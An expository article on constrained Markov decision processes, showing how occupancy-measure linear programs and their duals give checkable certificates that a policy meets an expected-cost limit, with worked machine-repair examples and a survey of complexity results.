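# Linear programming and occupancy measures as a way to verify constraints in reinforcement learning

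## What is being optimised, and what would it take to verify a constraint on it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions to take in a sequence of situations. The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. Researchers mostly solve MDPs by estimating how good each situation is, but they can also rewrite the problem as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is linear. This is useful for safety because every linear program has a related problem, called its dual, whose solutions serve as short proofs. Suppose an operator requires a controller's expected energy use, or its expected number of collisions, to stay below some limit. The dual can supply a proof that the controller meets the limit, or that no controller could, and a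 small independent program can check the proof.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. Each step also yields a numerical reward r(s, a), which the designer wants more of. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state.

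Since the process may run forever, a plain sum of rewards can be infinite. The standard remedy is discounting: multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies below 1. The quantity to maximise is then the expected discounted total,

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

With discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A smaller γ gives less weight to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its undiscounted value.

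A cost c(s, a) has the same form as a reward, but the operator wants to limit it rather than maximise it. It might be the energy a step uses, or 1 for every step inside a forbidden area and 0 elsewhere. C(π) is its expected discounted total under policy π. The goal in a constrained MDP (CMDP) is to find the policy with the largest J(π) among those with C(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit. With γ = 0.99, a limit of d = 1 means that the average cost per step, weighted by the discount, can be at most 0.01.

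### Why not fold the limit into the reward?

A common shortcut is to drop the constraint and maximise a single reward r − λc, where λ is a fixed weight on the cost. This shortcut rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example in which maximising one reward violates a constraint on another. An agent in the left state can stay there and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. An agent already in the right state earns +1 on both. The goal is to maximise the expected first reward while keeping the expected second reward non-negative, counting only the first step (γ = 0). Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8. If it always moves from there, the second reward averages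 −0.6, which violates the constraint. If it never moves, it satisfies the constraint but averages only 0.2 on the first reward. The best policy that satisfies the constraint moves with probability 0.25 and averages 0.4 on the first reward.

If we add λ times the second reward to the first, moving right is worth 1 − λ, so the agent always moves when λ is below 1 and never moves when λ is above 1. The correct value of λ is 1, but at that value all policies tie, including those that break the limit, so maximising the combined reward does not identify the right policy.

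*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no single reward function ranks policies the same way as "maximise one reward, subject to a threshold on another", except in degenerate cases where the two rewards already rank policies alike or the threshold lies at or beyond the edge of what policies can reach. The result concerns rewards that must order all policies correctly, not just put the right one on top. For any given deterministic policy, some reward function meets the weaker requirement of making it optimal, but a designer would generally need to know the policy first to write that function down.

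*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the conflict between constraints and a single reward to the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, independence, requires that if A is preferred to B, a coin flip between A and any third option C is preferred to a coin flip between B and C. Limits on expected cost can violate this axiom. If B earns more reward than A but exceeds the limit, A is preferred. But if C's expected cost is far enough below the limit, both coin flips comply, and the one with B is preferred because it earns more. Although this could be a reason to distrust constraints rather than single rewards, it makes little difference to verification, because the limit usually comes from outside (a regulation, a battery, a contract) and someone will ask whether the system meets it.

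Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the same practical complaint about deep learning generally in *Position*. A weight sets an exchange rate between cost and performance, but the resulting level of cost is only discovered afterwards. In their example, a network had to be at least 50% sparse, and finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. Stating the required level instead gives a claim that is either true or false.

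Penalising only the excess over the limit works better, but the weight still has to be large enough. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared such a penalty with a hard constraint for heating and cooling simulated buildings, using the same model and solver for both. The weight that did best on 30 training scenarios scored 0.2% better than the hard constraint on those scenarios. On 48 unseen buildings it scored 3.9% worse, and the loss of comfort nearly doubled, because the cost of keeping a building comfortable varies with the building and the climate. A weight ten times larger closed the gap. *CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties, such as squared ones, typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, and large weights make training noisy or overcautious. Penalties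 are better suited to requirements that aren't really limits. When a violation mattered less than the cost of avoiding it, Chen and colleagues found the penalty better by up to 28%.

### A linear program and its dual

A machine has a fast mode and a careful mode, and may also stand idle. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of time it spends in the two modes. Fast mode earns 5 and causes 4 units of wear; careful mode earns 2 and causes 1. Average wear must not exceed 2. The problem is to

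maximise 5x₁ + 2x₂

subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 (time), 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 (wear), and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The permitted points form a four-sided region, and a linear objective reaches its maximum over that region at a corner. The objective is 0 at (0, 0), 2.5 at (½, 0), 3 at (⅓, ⅔) and 2 at (0, 1), so the best schedule runs fast a third of the time.

Someone who doubts that 3 is the maximum does not need to repeat the search. Adding the time constraint to the wear constraint gives 5x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, and the left side is exactly the earnings. More generally, multiply the time constraint by some y₁ ≥ 0 and the wear constraint by some y₂ ≥ 0, and add. If the resulting coefficients are at least 5 and 2, that is, if

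y₁ + 4y₂ ≥ 5 and y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2,

then y₁ + 2y₂ is an upper bound on what any schedule can earn. Choosing the weights to make this bound as small as possible is itself a linear program, the dual of the first. Any weights that satisfy its conditions form a feasible dual point. The pair (1, 1) proves the bound 3. The pair (0, 2) proves the bound 4, which is true but loose.

Weak duality is the general form of this observation: every feasible dual point bounds the value of every feasible point of the original program. For a program that maximises c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, the whole proof is one line,

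c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ y·b.

The first inequality holds because x is non-negative and the combined coefficients Aᵀy are at least c. The second holds because y is non-negative and Ax ≤ b. By this argument, called weak duality, any non-negative y with Aᵀy ≥ c proves a valid upper bound, even if y was a guess or came from a buggy solver. Strong duality adds that if the original program has an optimum, so does the dual, and the two values are equal, so some y proves a tight bound.

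The same arithmetic can prove that an operator's demand is impossible to meet. For example, the weights (1, 1) show that no schedule can earn 3.5 with wear of at most 2. The weight on the wear constraint, called a multiplier, also gives the rate at which the best earnings rise as the wear limit is raised. Here the multiplier is 1, so raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 raises the best earnings from 3 to 3.1.

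This machine is an MDP with a single state, since its options never change. With more states, the unknowns make up the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Flow constraints, one per state, replace the time constraint.

### What counts as a certificate

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a witness to the correctness of each answer. A separate checker reads the input, the answer and the witness, and accepts only if the witness proves the answer. For example, a program might decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The witness for "yes" is such a colouring, and the witness for "no" is a closed loop with an odd number of links, which cannot be coloured this way. The user has to see why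 an odd loop rules out a two-colouring, but does not have to know that every "no" case contains one. Similarly, a user who follows the one-line proof of weak duality can ignore strong duality and the solver.

A certificate for a cost limit has three parts: a claim, evidence and a checker. The claim must specify the transition probabilities, the starting distribution, the discount factor, the cost function and the limit d. It must also specify which policies it covers, because "this policy stays within d", "every policy does" and "no policy does" need different evidence. For an MDP, the evidence is typically a list of numbers, often one per state. The checker is a short program that puts those numbers into the required inequalities and tests each one. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, but a sound checker may still reject a true claim if the evidence is faulty.

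*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) turns known linear programming methods for MDPs into certifying ones. The motive is distrust of model checkers, the large programs that compute probabilities and expected costs for a given MDP. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in these programs: ordinary bugs, algorithms that nobody has noticed are unsound, floating-point rounding, and errors in outside components such as commercial solvers. If a correct checker accepts a result, none of these errors can have made it wrong. The 2025 paper also supplies a formally verified checker, which is far more practical than verifying the model checker itself.

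### What the user still has to trust

The proof is about the model, so the transition probabilities are the first thing to check. If the chance of a skid is 1% in the model but 2% in reality, the checker will accept a bound on expected skids that is half what it should be. In the heating study, the hard constraint applied to the temperature predicted for the next five minutes by an approximate model, which the controller kept re-estimating as it ran.

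A second assumption is that the cost function covers every relevant harm. A certificate bounds only what that function counts, so a harm assigned zero cost can occur arbitrarily often without violating the constraint.

Small arithmetic errors accumulate over a long horizon. With γ = 0.999, an error of one millionth at each step can shift the total by one thousandth, which matters when a policy is exactly at the constraint's limit, as optimal policies tend to be. Using exact fractions removes the problem but takes more computing time.

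Last, the policy that the checker examined has to be the policy that runs. Chen and colleagues trained neural-network policies that sample their actions from a normal distribution, then evaluated them by always taking the mean action. A certificate for one of these policies would not cover the other. In one variant, a further layer replaced the network's action with the nearest action that the model predicted to be acceptable, and kept the original action when no acceptable one existed. A certificate for this variant would have to describe the network, the layer and the exception together.

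### Certificates and test results

The usual evidence that a learned policy respects a limit is a low violation rate in tests. A thousand independent runs without a violation are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. Expected cost is harder to test when rare events dominate it. An accident that has a cost of 10,000 and happens once in 10,000 runs adds 1 to the expected cost, but a test of a thousand runs will miss it about nine times in ten, and it will then add nothing to the measured average. A certificate counts the accident's full contribution to the expected cost, provided the model includes the accident.

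Results also depend on the test conditions. As one of the learned heating policies trained with an adjustable penalty, its comfort loss kept falling on the training data but went back up on held-out scenarios. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can reveal bugs but cannot establish their absence. It recommends certificates, so that trust rests on a simple, verified program instead of a complicated one.

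Tests do have one advantage over certificates, because they can run on the real system and so can expose a wrong transition model. Checking a certificate relies on that model being correct. Each kind of evidence can miss errors that the other catches, so a careful operator would want both.

For a model with a few thousand states and known probabilities, the linear programming approach is exact, because there are finitely many inequalities and a checker can go through them all. People mostly turn to reinforcement learning when these conditions fail. They estimate the transition probabilities from data, which makes the claim uncertain. They describe states by a few features or a neural network, because there are too many states to give each its own number. In robotics and similar fields the state is continuous, so there are infinitely many inequalities to check. The question is how much of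 the proof still holds after each of these changes.

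## How does a control problem become a linear program?

The machine in the earlier example never changed state, so choosing its schedule was already a linear program. Now suppose the machine can break. While it is working, "careful" earns 1 and keeps it working, and "fast" earns 2 but breaks it with probability 0.2. Once broken, its only action is "repair", which earns 0, costs 1 and returns it to working. The machine starts out working, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

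This problem has two deterministic policies. Always choosing careful earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. Let v be the discounted total from always choosing fast, starting in the working state. A broken machine is then worth 0.9v, because the repair takes one step, so v = 2 + 0.9(0.8v + 0.2 × 0.9v) = 2 + 0.882v. This gives v = 16.95, so fast is better despite the breakdowns. With 100 states and two actions in each, there would be about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, too many to compare one by one.

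### The value LP

Let V*(s) be the largest expected discounted total that any policy can earn from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

The maximum makes this equation non-linear. But a number is at least as large as the maximum of a list exactly when it is at least as large as every item on the list. Replacing "equals" by "is at least" therefore gives one linear inequality for each state and action, the Bellman inequality:

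V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Any function V that satisfies all of these inequalities is an upper bound on what every policy can earn. To see this, follow any policy from s₀. The inequality gives V(s₀) ≥ E[r(s₀, a₀)] + γ E[V(s₁)]. Applying it again to V(s₁), then to V(s₂) and so on, gives after T steps

V(s₀) ≥ E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹ r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) ] + γᵀ E[V(s_T)].

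The last term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves the policy's expected total on the right. This argument holds however the policy picks its actions, including when they depend on the past.

V* satisfies the inequalities too, so it is the smallest function that does, in every state at once. Minimising a weighted sum of the values finds it. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in state s, the value LP is to

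minimise (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s), subject to the Bellman inequality for every s and a.

The factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into a discounted average per step. In *Linear Programming*, a lecture for a reinforcement learning course, Cevher (2025) derives the same program and requires μ(s) to be positive in every state. If μ(s) = 0 in some states, the minimum is still correct, but V can be too high in states that the optimal policy never reaches.

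For the machine, the inequalities are

- careful: V(working) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(working)
- fast: V(working) ≥ 2 + 0.72 V(working) + 0.18 V(broken)
- repair: V(broken) ≥ 0.9 V(working).

The smallest solution is V(working) = 16.949 and V(broken) = 15.254, to three decimals. The rounder values 17 and 15.3 also satisfy all three inequalities, which proves that no policy earns more than 17.

The three-decimal values are not a valid proof. The repair inequality requires V(broken) to be at least 0.9 × 16.949 = 15.2541, and 15.254 is slightly too small. An exact checker would correctly reject them, because the true optimum is 16.94915…, just above the claimed bound. If V violates some inequalities by at most δ, adding δ/(1 − γ) to every value makes them all hold. Here δ is 0.0001, so adding 0.001 to both values gives a valid bound of 16.95.

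### The occupancy LP

The dual comes from the same step as in the wear example: multiply each inequality by a non-negative weight and add. Let x(s, a) be the weight on the inequality for state s and action a. With the V terms moved to the left, the sum is

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) [ V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] ≥ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) r(s, a).

On the left, the total coefficient of V(s) is Σₐ x(s, a) − γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′). If this equals (1 − γ)μ(s) for every state, the left side is exactly the objective of the value LP, and the right side is a lower bound on it. The coefficients have to match exactly because V(s) can be positive or negative. Looking for the largest lower bound gives the occupancy LP:

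maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every s, and x ≥ 0.

The equations are the flow constraints. They can be read as describing a process that continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise restarts from μ. The left side is the share of time it spends in s. On the right, the first term is the flow into s from restarts and the second is the flow from steps that continue. Adding the equations over all states gives Σx = (1 − γ) + γ Σx, so the entries of x sum to 1.

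The machine has two flow constraints:

x(careful) + x(fast) = 0.1 + 0.9 [ x(careful) + 0.8 x(fast) + x(repair) ]

x(repair) = 0.18 x(fast).

Together they give x(careful) = 1 − 1.18 x(fast), so the feasible points form a line segment. The objective, x(careful) + 2x(fast), becomes 1 + 0.82 x(fast), which increases with x(fast). Since x(careful) cannot be negative, the optimum is x(fast) = 1/1.18 = 0.847, with x(careful) = 0 and x(repair) = 0.153, so the machine is broken for 15.3% of the discounted time. The normalised reward is 2 × 0.847 = 1.695, one tenth of the discounted total of 16.95.

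Sources differ in naming and scale. Cevher calls the value LP the primal, while Ye (2023), in *Open Questions on the Markov Decision/Game Process*, uses that name for the occupancy LP. Differences in scale are more dangerous. The 2026 course notes *Linear programming formulation* include the factor 1 − γ in the definition of the occupancy measure but omit it from the flow constraints, so the solutions sum to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. The always-fast policy has a repair cost of 0.153 on the normalised scale and 1.53 as a discounted total. A checker that compared the normalised cost with a limit meant for the discounted total would accept policies whose cost is up to ten times the limit.

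### Policies and feasible points

Two short proofs show that a list of weights x satisfies the flow constraints if and only if it is the occupancy measure of some policy.

First take any policy π. Its occupancy measure is

x_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Summing x_π(s, a) over actions gives the discounted share of time the policy spends in s. The t = 0 term of this sum is (1 − γ)μ(s). For each later t, the probability of being in s is the sum, over all pairs (s′, a′), of the probability of being in s′ and taking a′ one step earlier, times P(s | s′, a′). Taking one factor of γ out of these later terms and adding the t = 0 term gives the flow constraint for s, Σₐ x_π(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x_π(s′, a′). Multiplying the definition of x_π(s, a) by r(s, a) and summing over states and actions gives Σ r x_π = (1 − γ) J(π), so the objective of the occupancy LP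 is the policy's normalised reward.

Now take any x ≥ 0 that satisfies the flow constraints. Let m(s) = Σₐ x(s, a), and define a policy by

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / m(s),

with any choice of action where m(s) = 0. Let P_π(s | s′) be the chance of moving from s′ to s under this policy. Since x(s′, a′) = m(s′) π(a′ | s′), the flow constraints become

m(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′ P_π(s | s′) m(s′).

The policy's true state shares m_π satisfy the same equations, by the first proof, so the difference D = m − m_π satisfies D(s) = γ Σₛ′ P_π(s | s′) D(s′). Because the probabilities out of each state sum to 1, taking absolute values and summing over s gives Σ|D| ≤ γ Σ|D|. Since γ < 1, D must be 0, so m = m_π. Multiplying both sides by π(a | s) gives x = x_π.

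The first proof also applies to policies that depend on the past, so these policies have occupancy measures too. The second proof gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and expected cost. This helps with verification because if no x satisfies both the flow constraints and a cost limit, then no policy can meet that limit, even if it uses memory.

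*Linear programming formulation* notes that the corners of the feasible region correspond to deterministic policies. There is one flow constraint per state, and a corner has at most as many positive entries as there are flow constraints. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so it has exactly one. Since a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, some deterministic policy is optimal. The two ends of the machine's segment are "always careful" and "always fast".

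### Why not search over policies directly?

Let p be the probability of choosing fast when the machine is working. Solving the flow constraints gives a normalised reward of (1 + p)/(1 + 0.18p). This is nonlinear in p because p affects both the reward while the machine is working and how often it is working. At p = 0.5 the reward is 1.376, whereas a linear function would give 1.347, the average of the rewards at p = 0 and p = 1.

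The machine's curve rises steadily, so searching over p would still be easy. The search can become harder with just two successive choices. Suppose an agent goes through one door with probability p, then through a second with probability q, and finds a prize only if it goes through both. Its expected reward is proportional to pq. The agent finds the prize with probability 0 under the policy (0, 0), 1 under (1, 1), and ¼ under (½, ½), the policy halfway between them. If the reward were concave, the halfway probability would be at least ½, so the reward is not concave. Its slope at (0, 0) is also zero in both directions, so a gradient method that starts there never moves.

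The set of permitted policies can also be nonconvex. Suppose the prize is replaced with a hazard that the agent may reach with probability at most ¼. The policies (1, ¼) and (¼, 1) both comply, but the policy halfway between them reaches the hazard with probability 0.39.

These difficulties disappear when the problem is written in terms of x. Reward is linear in x, a cost limit is one more linear inequality, and the average of two feasible points is feasible. Averaging the machine's two extreme occupancy measures gives x(careful) = 0.5, x(fast) = 0.424 and x(repair) = 0.076, with a reward of exactly 1.347. The corresponding policy chooses fast with probability 0.424/0.924 = 0.459. On average, it behaves like a policy that tosses a coin once at the start and then always chooses careful or always chooses fast. The probability of choosing fast is below one half because a machine that always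 runs fast spends less time working.

Writing down the flow constraints requires knowing the transition probabilities. A method that adjusts the policy directly needs only a simulator or the real system, which is one reason most reinforcement learning uses such methods.

### Complementary slackness

The two programs fit together in a useful identity. For any V and any x that satisfies the flow constraints,

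(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s) − Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) x(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) [ V(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The left side of the equation is the gap between the bound given by V and the reward under x. The bracket is the slack in the Bellman inequality, its left side minus its right. If V satisfies the inequalities, every term on the right side of the equation is non-negative, so the gap is zero exactly when every term is zero. An optimal policy therefore has zero occupancy for any action with positive slack at V*, a condition called complementary slackness.

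At the machine's optimal values, fast and repair have zero slack, and careful has a slack of 16.949 − 1 − 15.254 = 0.695. Any policy falls short of the optimum by 0.695 times the share of time it spends on careful, so a policy that always chooses careful earns 1 instead of 1.695.

In reinforcement learning, the slack with its sign reversed is called the advantage of an action. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, use the slack to rule out actions before knowing the exact values. If every entry of V is within ε of V*, and an action's slack at V exceeds (1 + γ)ε, then no optimal policy uses that action. For the machine, the rounded values 17 and 15.3 are accurate enough for this test. They satisfy the Bellman equation to within 0.006, so they are within 0.006/(1 − γ) = 0.06 of the optimal values. The action careful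 has a slack of 0.7 at these values, well above 1.9 × 0.06 = 0.114, so no optimal policy uses it.

Some algorithms look for V and x together. Cevher presents them as a game on the expression

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) + Σ x(s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s) ],

in which one player chooses V to make it small and the other chooses x ≥ 0 to make it large. While the game is still going on, V usually violates some Bellman inequalities and x some flow constraints, so neither proves anything as it stands. V can still become a valid bound by the shift described above, provided someone can find its largest violation.

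### Where the formulation came from

George Dantzig introduced the simplex method for linear programs in 1947, and Bellman's dynamic programming dates from the 1950s. In 1960, Guy de Ghellinck, François d'Epenoux and Alan Manne each connected the two subjects by publishing a linear program for a Markov decision process. Many later works date d'Epenoux's paper to 1963, when it appeared in English. Ronald Howard's policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also appeared in 1960.

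The simplex method is closely related to policy iteration. It moves from one corner of the feasible region to a neighbouring one, which in the occupancy LP usually means changing the action in a single state. Dantzig's rule picks the change with the largest advantage. Howard's policy iteration changes the action in every state where a change would be an improvement.

In 1988 Vivek Borkar took a more geometric approach, now known as the convex analytic method. The method is to show that the set of all occupancy measures is convex, then derive facts about optimal policies from its extreme points. It also works for continuous states and actions, where the linear program has infinitely many unknowns.

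### How hard is the linear program to solve?

With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the value LP has |S| unknowns and |S||A| inequalities. The occupancy LP has |S||A| unknowns and |S| equations, with x non-negative. A thousand states with ten actions each give 10,000 occupancy unknowns, which is routine for modern solvers.

The classical alternative, value iteration, applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to a guess, and each pass shrinks the error by a factor of γ. Reducing the error a millionfold takes about 130 passes at γ = 0.9 but nearly 14,000 at γ = 0.999. Cevher therefore recommends linear programming for long horizons, since the running times of general solvers do not grow with 1/(1 − γ) in this way.

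Efficient algorithms for linear programs can be weakly or strongly polynomial. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that linear programs have had weakly polynomial algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan analysed the ellipsoid method. The number of arithmetic steps these algorithms take can grow with the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm takes a number of steps that depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. Graur and colleagues describe a stricter definition of strongly polynomial that also limits memory. Without such a limit, an algorithm could use n multiplications to compute 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a number with far too many digits to write down.

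Ye (2011), in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*, proved that both classical methods are strongly polynomial for MDPs when the discount factor is fixed. This was a surprise, because the simplex method with the same rule can take exponentially many steps on general linear programs. The proof shows that after a limited number of iterations, at least one non-optimal action drops out and never returns. Since there are only so many non-optimal actions, the method must finish. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick then improved the bound for policy iteration to about

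n/(1 − γ) · log( m/(1 − γ) )

iterations, where m is the number of states and n the number of state-action pairs. For a thousand states, going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.999 makes this bound 150 times larger.

The running-time bound for Ye's 2005 algorithm depends on the discount factor γ only through log(1/(1 − γ)), and Graur and colleagues sped up this kind of method in June 2026. For a thousand states and 10,000 state-action pairs, the leading term of the bound falls from about 10¹⁶ to about 4 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The bound still grows with the number of decimal places needed to distinguish γ from 1, so these algorithms are strongly polynomial only for a fixed γ. In a 2023 talk, Ye listed the case of an arbitrary discount factor as an open problem.

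Researchers have found strongly polynomial algorithms for some special cases of linear programming. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2025) covers programs in which each column, the list of coefficients for one unknown, has at most two non-zero coefficients. In the occupancy LP, the column for an action has a non-zero coefficient for the current state and one for each other state that the action can lead to. The machine has only two states, so its LP qualifies, as does the LP of any MDP with deterministic transitions. A limit on repairs would add a third non-zero coefficient to the repair column, and the LP would no longer qualify. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described the general case as an outstanding open question in October 2026.

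On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists it among that day's results, and *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the method is deterministic. The algorithm settles the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics. It also answers Ye's question about MDPs, since γ enters the occupancy LP only as part of the coefficients. Any number of cost limits can be added, because each is another row in the LP.

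Another of that day's results disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which was about how many edges it takes to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another. Huiberts explains that, as a result, no method that only moves between corners along edges can run in polynomial time on all linear programs. The occupancy LP without cost limits doesn't have this problem. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, changing the action in one state moves along an edge, so the number of edges needed to get between any two corners is at most the number of states.

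These theorems matter less for verification than one might expect, because the checker uses only V or x and does not depend on how the solver found them. Ye points out that policy iteration was remarkably successful in practice for decades while its proven worst case was exponential.

### When the number of states is exponential

All of these results measure effort against the size of the linear program, which can be enormous even when the problem is easy to describe. For example, a page is enough to describe a problem in which fifty copies of the machine share one repair crew that can repair only one machine at a time. But each machine can be working or broken, so there are 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵. Choosing careful or fast for each working machine brings the number of state-action pairs to at least 3⁵⁰, about 7 × 10²³.

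An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in these numbers takes time exponential in the number of machines. Even an instant solver would not help much, because storing its answer, V, would take nine petabytes at eight bytes per state. Checking V requires testing one inequality per state-action pair, which would take about 23 million years at a billion tests per second.

This is the "curse of dimensionality". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how researchers using exact dynamic programming have worked around it, either by choosing small problems or by converting large ones into smaller ones. The fifty-machine problem can be made smaller because the machines are identical. Only the number of broken machines matters, which leaves 51 states instead of 2⁵⁰. If the machines all had different failure rates and repair costs, that reduction would no longer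 be exact. V would then need a compact formula, and the checker would need a way to prove the inequalities for many states at once.

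## How are limits on cost added, and what policies result?

A limit on expected cost adds one row to the occupancy LP. A policy's normalised cost is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), or c·x for short, so the limit reads

c·x ≤ d.

Each limit adds a row to the linear program. Any x that satisfies the flow constraints is still the occupancy measure of some policy, so any x that also satisfies the new rows comes from a policy that meets the limits. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard account of this program.

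Suppose the machine's operator wants it to be broken for at most 9% of the discounted time. Each repair costs 1, so the limit is x(repair) ≤ 0.09. Since x(repair) = 0.18 x(fast), this means x(fast) ≤ 0.5. The reward, 1 + 0.82 x(fast), increases with x(fast), so the optimum is x(careful) = 0.41, x(fast) = 0.50 and x(repair) = 0.09, with a reward of 1.41. When the machine is working, which is 91% of the discounted time, the policy chooses fast with probability 50/91, or about 0.55.

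An MDP without limits has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but there may be no such policy once a limit is added. If the machine starts out broken, the first repair alone adds 0.1 to the normalised cost, so no policy can meet the limit of 0.09. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the Bellman equation may also fail under such limits. The best action in a state depends on how much cost the policy incurs elsewhere, so working backwards one state at a time no longer finds the optimum.

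### The multiplier

The dual of the enlarged program has one extra unknown, the multiplier λ ≥ 0 on the cost limit. It is to

minimise (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) + λd

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

These are the Bellman inequalities for the combined reward r − λc. Any λ and V that satisfy them bound the reward of every policy that meets the limit, because

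r·x ≤ r·x + λ(d − c·x) = (r − λc)·x + λd ≤ (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) + λd.

The first step holds because a compliant policy has c·x ≤ d, and the last step applies the value LP's bound to the combined reward.

For the machine, take λ = 41/9, V(working) = 10 and V(broken) = 40/9. The inequalities then hold with equality:

- careful: 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10
- fast: 10 = 2 + 0.72 × 10 + 0.18 × 40/9
- repair: 40/9 = −41/9 + 0.9 × 10.

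These three numbers give the bound 0.1 × 10 + (41/9) × 0.09 = 1.41, so no compliant policy earns more than 1.41. Raising d from 0.09 to 0.10 would raise the best reward by 0.01 × 41/9 = 0.0456. Once d exceeds 0.153, the cost of always choosing fast, the limit has no effect and the multiplier is zero.

Strong duality holds because this is a linear program. It therefore also holds for the original problem of choosing a policy, even though reward and cost are not linear in the policy's action probabilities.

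### The Slater condition

Many results on learning also assume the Slater condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below every limit. Linear programs don't need this for strong duality, but it puts a ceiling on the multiplier. Let R* be the best compliant normalised reward. Suppose some policy earns R₀ and has slack ζ, meaning that its cost is d − ζ. At the optimal multiplier λ*, the dual value is R*, and it is at least R₀ + λ*ζ. Therefore

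λ* ≤ (R* − R₀)/ζ.

For the machine, always choosing careful earns 1 and has slack 0.09. The upper bound on the multiplier is 0.41/0.09 = 41/9, and here the multiplier equals that bound. If the limit were 0, only "always careful" would comply, it would have no slack, and every λ of at least 41/9 would be optimal.

The smaller the slack, the larger the multiplier can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the safest policy has a slack of 0.001, the upper bound on λ is 1,000. Learning algorithms often use this bound to cap λ, which requires knowing the slack in advance. If the transition probabilities are known, an operator can find the slack by solving one more linear program, which minimises c·x.

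### Why the best policy may randomise

The (cost, reward) pairs of the machine's policies fill the line segment from (0, 1) for always careful to (0.153, 1.695) for always fast. Cost reaches its limit of 0.09 at the point (0.09, 1.41), between the two deterministic policies, so the best policy within the limit has to mix the actions.

The earlier count of positive entries at a corner extends to any number of limits. Each limit adds a row to the linear program, which allows one more positive entry, so K limits require at most K extra actions across all states. With a thousand states and two limits, some optimal policy therefore takes a fixed action in at least 998 states.

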